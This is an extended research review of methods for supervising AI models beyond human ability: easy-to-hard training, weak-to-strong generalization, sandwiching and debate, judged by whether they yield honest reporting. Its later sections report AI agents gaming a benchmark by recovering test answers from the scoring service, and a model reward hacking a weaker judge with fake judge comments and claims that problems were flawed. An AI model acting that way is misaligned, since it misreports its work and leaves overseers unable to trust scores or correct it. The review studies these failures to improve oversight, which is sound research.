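| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human; two or three levels | Examples in the prompt or light fine-tuning | Untrained and hard-trained models |
| Sun and colleagues | Human; levels 1–3 against 4–5 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a judge | Models trained on all levels |
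| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models; ten bins | Fine-tuning on one bin | Untrained model only |

The choice of difficulty measure matters most for honesty. Honest reporting becomes important when a model knows something people don't, as is the case for many questions that people find hard. Most of the medical questions that were hardest for people were easy for models, so training on easy questions would only have to get a model to say what it already knows. Kordi and colleagues' hardest bin contains questions that most models get wrong. If a model trained on easy questions also fails on these, it most likely doesn't know the answers. Their results are therefore good evidence that training on easy questions won't reliably make a model better at questions that models find hard, but weak evidence that honesty fails to transfer. For tasks that are hard for people and models alike, as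 some judgements about AI safety may be, a developer needs both skill and honesty to transfer.

The studies agree more than their titles suggest that results get worse as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widens. SGR fell from 74% to 57% when Hase and colleagues trained on third-grade instead of eighth-grade examples, and Kordi and colleagues saw the same decline in finer steps of difficulty. But nobody can say how wide the gap is for a question without a known answer. School grades don't apply to unsolved scientific problems, and the Rasch model can't place such problems on a difficulty scale because fitting it requires knowing which answers were right.

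The baseline explains part of the conflict between results on ARC, where Hase and colleagues found an SGR near 100% and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain. Both results can be true because, if training on hard questions adds very little, training on easy ones can recover all of that gain and still add very little. Kordi and colleagues did not test models on the same bin they were trained on, so they had no hard-trained model to compare with and could not calculate SGR. They also started with models already trained to follow instructions, so further examples could help them less and harm them more.

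On MATH, fine-tuning such models on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so Kordi and colleagues replaced many of the solutions with correct ones written by the models. All of the MATH problems they used came from level 5, so training on problems people consider easy can't explain the drop. Copying an unfamiliar style of solution can evidently lower accuracy by itself. Some of the scores below the untrained baseline may have a similar cause. They may also come from the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each answer, which could cut off the working on problems that need more.

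The training method can also reverse the result. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares methods on planning problems. Training on easy problems improved accuracy on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, the only method Kordi and colleagues used. But reinforcement learning on easy questions doesn't always help. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a model trained on easy questions about charts soon got about 90% of them right and then had little left to learn. Its scores on two benchmarks fell by about 1%, whereas training on hard questions raised them by 17% and 12%.

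Difficulty mattered least in Li, Kong and colleagues' *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which studied on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes solutions and is trained on whether a teacher model would have been more or less likely to write each word. Training on grade-school problems gave over 80% of the improvement from training on a broad mix. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved. The student learns the teacher's way of reasoning, so the choice of problems hardly matters. But the method requires a teacher that already behaves as people want on hard questions. If nobody can check the answers, nobody can confirm that the teacher is honest, and the student could learn its dishonesty just as easily.

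Tasks that people can't label may also differ from training tasks in more than difficulty. When the planning study kept the difficulty range but changed how the problems were represented, most of the benefit disappeared and some models got worse. *MetaLint* (2025) suggests that transfer can depend on giving the model a written rule. Its models learned to find violations of coding rules that a program can detect, then looked for violations of subtler rules that people had picked out by hand. Models given the text of each rule succeeded, but one trained on the same examples without it scored zero on the hard set. People may be unable to write such a rule for a fuzzy task, such as judging how much an experiment proves.

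### Leaked questions and labelled answers

All four datasets that Hase and colleagues used were public before the experiments, and they could not rule out *contamination*, which is when a model's pretraining text includes the test questions and answers. A contaminated model could recall answers instead of working them out. One of the models they tested, Qwen-72B, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA.

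Contamination can look like perfect transfer. Suppose a model has memorized the hard answers but needs a few examples to give them in the expected form. Easy examples will then work as well as hard ones, and SGR will be 100% even though nothing has carried over from easy questions to hard ones. If the model gives the memorized answers even without examples, all three scores will be high and close together, so a small error will change SGR a lot.

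Ranking questions by model performance doesn't correct for leaks, because a leaked question looks easy when many models have seen the answer. Kordi and colleagues' scale may therefore partly reflect which questions had leaked. They acknowledge that overlap with pretraining data could have inflated accuracy, and like Hase and colleagues they recommend test questions collected after the models' training cutoff. Private questions would also work if they don't leak.

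New questions still need answers to mark against. Pandit and colleagues used 80 recent Olympiad problems with official solutions, and experts spent over 500 hours marking 200 attempts at them. This was possible because mathematicians can agree on whether a step follows. Somebody was able to label every "hard" question in these studies. Questions on which experts disagree or have no method are either left out of the datasets or removed when the organizers check the labels.

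Hase and colleagues concluded that supervising models on hard tasks "may be easier than previously thought", but warned that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort can produce a reliable label, such as unsolved problems in science. Such questions are most of what this research is meant to help with. An easy-to-hard experiment can show that training transfers across a particular step in difficulty, but more labelled data alone can't show whether the step to unlabelled questions is similar.

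### What would make these tests of honesty

All three main studies measure accuracy, not honesty. The model has to choose one of four answers on ARC and MMLU, and yes or no on StrategyQA. It can't say that it doesn't know, so it must guess when it has no idea of the answer. Because experts wrote the answer keys, one would expect a high SGR from both an honest reporter and a simulator of a well-informed human.

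Researchers could first find hard questions that the model demonstrably knows the answers to. As in the French experiment, they could train one copy briefly on hard questions and see which ones it answers correctly, asking each in several forms to rule out lucky guesses. They could then see how the copy trained on easy questions answers the same ones. Average scores don't show which questions each copy gets right. Two copies that score 59% and 60% may be right about almost the same questions, or each may miss many that the other gets right.

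To distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator, the test also needs questions that the checker would get wrong. For example, non-experts could label easy physics questions that they reliably get right, and the hard questions could be ones where non-experts share a known misconception and physicists know the answer. After training on the easy labels, an honest model that has learned the physics should give the physicists' answer, while a simulator of the non-experts should give the misconception. A model that hasn't learned the physics should make less predictable mistakes. The model would need some indication of whose labels it was trained on, or a simulator might predict the physicists' answers instead. Standard benchmarks include some misconceptions among their wrong answers, but their training labels come from people who don't hold those misconceptions.

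Honesty also includes reporting uncertainty. Researchers could let models decline to answer or give a probability, then check whether stated confidence falls as accuracy does on harder questions. Li, Chen and colleagues came close to this when they compared models' difficulty ratings with the models' own mistakes. Given one question a model had missed and one it had got right, the model rated the missed question as harder only 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. But they had asked how hard each question would be for students and had shown the model the correct answer, so the result doesn't establish that models can't tell when they are likely to be wrong. A more direct test would train a model on easy questions to estimate how likely its own answers are to be right, then check the accuracy of its estimates on hard ones.

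A model can also give a correct final answer with a false account of how it reached it. In *ProcessBench* (2024), human experts checked the steps of solutions with correct final answers. They found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for a set of Olympiad problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. Accuracy therefore overstates the quality of the reasoning most on hard problems, where people depend most on the model's explanation. A wrong step may still be an honest mistake. To check, researchers would have to ask the model about that step separately, when it isn't defending a solution, and see whether it judges the step differently.

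## Experiments in which a weaker model supplies the labels

Easy-to-hard experiments mostly use correct training labels, but human checkers make mistakes, and those mistakes favour a human simulator, a model that predicts what the checkers would say. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a strong model learns from flawed labels. They wanted to know how people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. No such system existed to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

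### A small model in place of the supervisor

The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels. This gave them a *weak supervisor*, which usually did better than chance but made many mistakes. The supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model, the *student*, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its score, the *ceiling*, stands for everything the large model knows about the task.

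The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) places the student between the other two:

PGR = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

Each term is accuracy on the same test questions, scored against ground truth. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had gone through pretraining only. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Results differed sharply between the three kinds of task:

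| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-choice language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
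| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never over 20% | Little benefit |

Student models nearly always outperformed their weaker supervisors, which is surprising because they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. But the results were worst on the task closest to how developers train chatbots, which was predicting people's preferences, as a reward model does. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

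The preference task has another problem as a test of honesty. Its "correct" label is a person's choice between two answers, so a student that closed the whole gap would predict human approval very well, just as a human simulator would. The language questions and chess puzzles are more informative because their right answers don't depend on what the checker likes.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

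With unlimited training data, a student fitted to weak labels should reproduce its supervisor exactly, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training examples. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on preferences, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large studies in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew, even when the two models differed greatly in capacity. More training on flawed human labels could therefore bring a model closer to a human simulator.

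One way to look for copying is to count how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement than that, which means the student shared more mistakes with the supervisor than it made on questions the supervisor got right. Some of the shared mistakes may be on questions that are hard for both models. On a two-choice question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, even if neither learned it from the other.

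To discourage copying, the researchers added a *confidence loss*, an extra term in training that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. If the student is nearly sure that a statement is true but the supervisor has labelled it false, plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards "false" and the extra term pulls it back towards "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes. It made results slightly worse for smaller students.

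The confidence loss helps only if the student's confident predictions are true. In this experiment they mostly were, perhaps because a large pretrained model already had good representations of the subjects. If a model were instead confident about what a person would say, the same loss could strengthen that prediction.

No remedy worked on every task. Training a chain of gradually larger models, each labelling examples for the next, helped considerably on chess but made little difference on the language questions and none on preferences. PGR on preferences rose by 10 to 20 points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

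### Where the measurement starts

PGR measures progress from the supervisor's score, regardless of what the student could do before training. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 40%, the trained student scores 52% and the ceiling is 60%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 60%. If the student scored 30% before training, the weak labels raised its score by 22 points. If it scored 55%, they lowered its score by three points, but PGR is still 60%. SGR, which measures progress from the untrained student's score, would be −60% in that case.

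In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a supervisor model with 1 billion parameters averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% untrained, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. PGR, which is measured from the supervisor's score, would be about 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the untrained student's score, and by that measure the weak labels produced only 12% of the gain that correct labels did.

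The untrained score may also have been high for some of the original experiments. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so their knowledge was fairly easy to draw out. But an untrained score depends on the prompt, and a poor prompt can understate the model's knowledge, which makes later training look more effective than it is.

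In mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found large gains that barely depended on the source of the labels. Their student model had 8 billion parameters and scored 18.9% on competition problems before training. With labels from teachers that themselves scored about 4%, 11% and 19%, it reached 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8%. With correct labels, it reached 27% to 29%. The weakest teacher was almost as useful as much better ones, so most of the improvement probably comes from practice at the task rather than from correct information in the labels. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, a few solved examples had a similar effect on grade-school arithmetic.

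PGR alone therefore can't show whether training on weak labels makes a model report knowledge it wouldn't otherwise report. Researchers would also need the model's score with a good prompt before that training, and the trained model's answers to the questions its supervisor got wrong.

### Small models do not make human mistakes

Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of a human supervisor, and they warned that imitation may be easier to avoid with a small model's mistakes than with a human's. An English speaker with little French, for example, is likely to read *sensible* as "sensible", though it means "sensitive". A model pretrained on human writing has probably seen that mistake many times, along with explanations of why people make it, but it has had little reason to learn what a much smaller model gets wrong. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied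 fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. With human mistakes the trend could reverse, since larger models are better at predicting people.

They also made artificial supervisors with different kinds of errors. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, so a good result with one supervisor is weak evidence about another that is equally accurate. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers the explanation that a student tends to adopt the errors that fit how it already represents the data and to correct the others.

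Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this for students that learn a linear rule, such as a simple classifier fitted to a model's fixed internal representations. The result depends on how much of a supervisor's error the student learns. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

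They then constructed two worlds that share the same questions, supervisors' labels and trained students, and differ only in which answers are correct. The student trained on a certain supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other. A developer could not tell which world was the real one even with unlimited unlabelled data. Correct labels would settle the question, but an unsupervisable domain has none. The theorem doesn't cover the full fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear, but fine-tuning offers no obvious way to supply the missing information.

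Human supervisors also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained weak supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of these, the student trained on the labels ended up less accurate than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. In the original experiments, the supervisor had learned from the same kind of data it later labeled. A person who can check grammar but not tone lacks this advantage when judging tone.

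Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several weak supervisors at once. Their student starts with the examples all the supervisors agree on, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without any labels known to be correct. The method beat the best alternatives by 33% to 57%, depending on the task. But it relies on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, the student will learn it from the start, because the mistake will be among the examples they agree on.

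### Human answers in the pretraining text

The second weakness of the analogy is that the student may have already seen human writing about the test tasks before the experiment. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that their models' training data included simple science questions much like those in one of their test sets. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge might not appear in any human writing, and they expected such knowledge to be harder to draw out.

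In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect changed during pretraining. They took 154 saved copies of one model with about 7 billion parameters and 317 of another, from the start of pretraining to the end, and trained a simple classifier on each copy's internal representations. A model with 1 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the task was to predict which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. Students made from the earliest copies did not outperform this supervisor. Later ones did, and their advantage grew before levelling off. The advantage also correlated with how well a simple classifier could read the relevant distinction from the model's representations.

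Pretraining clearly matters. It builds general representations of language and the world, and it also exposes the model to people's answers. Both increase as pretraining goes on, so either could explain the growing advantage. Christiano's idea of leaving a subject out of pretraining could separate the two effects if a second model were pretrained on an equal amount of text that included the subject.

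Leaked test questions are the extreme case. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text included copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers altered the problems. A leak could therefore favour the large student in a weak-to-strong experiment, because it would have memorized more of the answers than its small supervisor. The problem has grown since 2023. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models, straight after pretraining, reproduce whole benchmark questions and their reference answers when neither is in the prompt.

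A small experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that weak supervision can work even when the student saw no human answers in pretraining. The student had learned from images alone, without labels. It was then trained on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. However, the task was to recognize everyday objects, which is far from knowing something that no person knows.

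### Filtering and rewriting the labels

Later researchers have often tried to keep the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer. They used the strong model's own answers as labels for those questions and the weak labels for the rest. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations how likely each label was to be right, and discarded the labels with the lowest scores. The student that had barely improved with unfiltered labels reached 80.9% with filtered ones, close to its score with correct labels.

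Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed correct answers to a different set of multiple-choice questions to build the filter. It also worked on new question sets in the same format, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. A developer who used it on questions without known answers would be relying on the same kind of transfer the experiment was meant to test. Filtering can also remove the hard questions, because weak supervisors get those wrong most often. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that only removing wrong labels could leave students worse at hard problems, and its method improved the questions as well as the labels.

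Another approach, *label refinement*, shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples and asks it to write better labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach mathematically. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, such as different personas, and assumes that developers want to bring out one of them. The weakly labelled examples give the model some evidence of which one, but because the labels are imperfect, some weight remains on the others. Within this framework, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels reaches the desired behaviour, even with unlimited data.

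The results of a small experiment with real models matched the analysis. Direct training on weak labels made the strong model less accurate, while refinement preserved its accuracy but did not fully bring out the persona. An idealized method preserved accuracy and brought out the persona. It sorts the strong model's answers into groups and trains only on the group most like the weak examples. Somerstep and colleagues doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It would also be risky for honesty, because if people label the examples and get some wrong, the group most like those examples may consist of a human simulator's answers.

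### Automated search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents could do this research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and their main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

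Many of the agents' methods relied on the student's own judgement. One method, which scored 0.93, rewarded confident answers that stayed the same when the two options swapped places, but a consistent simulator would earn that reward too.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set guided their search and the score of 0.97 is partly the result of selection. Performance on other tasks is better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports scores for the two best methods after the researchers adjusted the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. According to Wen and colleagues, it depended heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were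 much poorer for code. They also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

The agents also gamed the score. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept whichever training runs happened to score well, or recovered test answers from the scoring service. Others ran code to check whether it was correct, bypassing both supervisor and student. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the system. They caught the tricks because they had the correct answers and could read the agents' methods. Without known answers, PGR could not be calculated, and any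 substitute score would be open to the same tricks, which would be harder to detect.

A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), applied the same kind of search more directly to honesty. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and concealing uncertainty. The researchers used no weak supervisor and measured gains from the untrained model. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, while the researchers kept another hidden. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

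## Sandwiching: non-experts supervise and experts grade

Results with model supervisors may not hold for human ones. In sandwiching, which the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the supervisors are people. Her example was GPT-3, which was trained on a great deal of medical text and could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but tended by default to imitate them. People without medical training who wanted its best advice would have trouble recognizing it, but a doctor could tell them how well they had done. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the doctor's.

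The non-experts may question the model, train it or use other models to help them, but experts may only grade the result at the end. Cotra suggested having people who can't program train a model to write short programs, or having English speakers with only a dictionary train one to translate French. The second idea resembles Christiano's French experiment, except that sandwiching aims to find ways to help non-experts supervise well. Sandwiching therefore bears mainly on optimism about oversight, not on optimism about generalization.

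### What a sandwiching project needs

Suppose a model reads whole scientific papers and answers questions about them, but its supervisors see only the abstracts. A sandwiching project needs a trusted metric, and here people who have read the full papers can grade the answers. It also needs a model more capable than its supervisors, which this one is because it has the full text. When the difference is in knowledge, researchers can train a copy of the model on expert labels and check whether the copy outperforms the supervisors.

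Finally, the supervisors must have no access to expert help. If they could ask someone who had read the paper, a good result might only show that that person had understood it.

Training on the supervisors' unaided ratings must also produce answers that full readers do not approve of, since otherwise no better method would be needed. The cause should be the ratings and not a lack of ability in the model. One sign of this would be that a larger model trained on the same ratings did no better.

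The supervisors might use a second model to pick out the passage most relevant to each question, and reward an answer only if the passage supports it. This could still go wrong, because a passage may be misleading out of context. For example, a paper might report that a drug worked and explain two pages later that the effect disappeared in a larger trial.

Experiments that hide text from supervisors are cheap and have clear answers, but the supervisors would understand the missing pages if they saw them. People supervising a model with knowledge no human has might see everything and still not understand it. Non-expert supervisors are therefore a better analogy, but these experiments need a model that knows the subject well and experts who can grade its answers.

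### The first experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version of sandwiching at Anthropic. One group of five people answered exam questions from MMLU. Another answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model and another 100 without it.

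| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Some participants asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that the model could not defend its earlier reply. They asked the model for quotations they could look up when the questions were about the stories.

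The scores exclude one person from each group who, without help, had done far better than the others and better than the model. Bowman and colleagues removed them because sandwiching requires supervisors who know less than the model. They acknowledged that removing them also made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

They left out two parts of Cotra's design. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the expert graders. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. The feedback probably taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

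The model's help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### People who trust the model too much

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found a simpler possible explanation for the exam results. Participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Longer conversations might also just be a sign of harder questions, but that strategy could still explain the scores. Someone who knows 43 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57. If that person copies the model instead of guessing, without evaluating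 its answers, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to about 75. Both figures match the table.

Such a strategy stops working when the supervisor has no knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on which ordinary people would have little to contribute. Each of their 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right for three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to it.

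The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

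In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's own answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions would not work against a human simulator that answers consistently.

More time and outside information did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. They scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This is consistent with *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information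 that supports an existing belief.

### Why researchers record beliefs beforehand

A judge who gives the right answer after talking to a model may have known it already. A final score of 71% would suggest good supervision if people had started at 50%, but no improvement if they had started at 71%. To measure the starting point, researchers can ask a separate group to answer without help. Bowman and colleagues got a similar baseline by having the same people answer a second set of questions without help. Recording each person's belief beforehand also lets researchers see who changed their mind and in which direction.

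In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about a subject and then had it judge debates on that subject. The debates slightly strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was mistaken. Overall accuracy fell only from 52.3% to 50.8%, so the average alone would not reveal these opposite changes.

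In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who could not find the flaw alone will recognize it when the opposing model points it out. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Both give the judge a capable model's arguments, but only debate adds an opponent. If researchers instead compared debate with an unaided judge, they couldn't tell whether any gain came from the opponent or from the extra information.

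Consultancy also resembles ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model presents its answer as persuasively as it can and a person rates it. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%, which makes excessive trust easy to detect. But the consultant may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen, and a real model won't be wrong exactly half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model picks the answer it defends, so a judge who always believes it scores as well as the model. Recchia and colleagues used this version, and people still had trouble matching the model.

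### Debate with human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. About half began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two more specific claims, such as claims about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and then saw a debate or questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 served as both the debaters and the consultant.

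Debate significantly raised the judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and with around a hundred people in each condition, its final score was not clearly better than guessing. People corrected some of their mistakes but did not become reliable supervisors. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

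In another condition, judges saw a debate on one claim and answered a question about a related one. They scored 58.4%, up from 50.6% before the debate, though this gain could easily have been due to chance. This condition tests whether the judges' corrected beliefs carry over, but not whether the debaters would be honest about the second claim.

AI judges benefited less. When they received no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that a debate procedure tested on people will also work when a weaker model replaces them. The results don't show that people are better at judging, because most of these models started with far more knowledge than the human judges.

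In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an AI judge benefits from debate. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. They weighted right and wrong solutions equally when scoring the judge's labels, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

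The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut one of these gains to 7 points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference. In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results give developers reason to measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before relying on debate.

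Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rounds of argument. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels, so they couldn't see whether a model would learn to exploit the judges' remaining errors.

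### What happens when the judge's verdict becomes the reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Reward hacking* is learning to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. They trained the model on competition-style mathematics problems but kept the correct answers out of training, using them only to evaluate the results.

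In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It claimed problems were flawed, used authoritative language and inserted fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy did not collapse.

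The highest accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. (Kenton and colleagues call this "performance gap recovered", but they measure the gap from the score of the model trained without a critic, not from the weak supervisor's own score.) The two-point advantage is small, and debate's steadier accuracy may matter more, since developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

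In early debate trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, current models trained to debate will learn to exploit the judge.

### Wider gaps in ability

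A procedure that works when the supervisor is slightly weaker may fail when the supervisor is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly success declines. They had models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through another model, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they predict the overseer's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings:

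P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ɢ)/400))

Here *E*ɢ is the overseer's rating in the game and *E*ₕ is its opponent's. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty.

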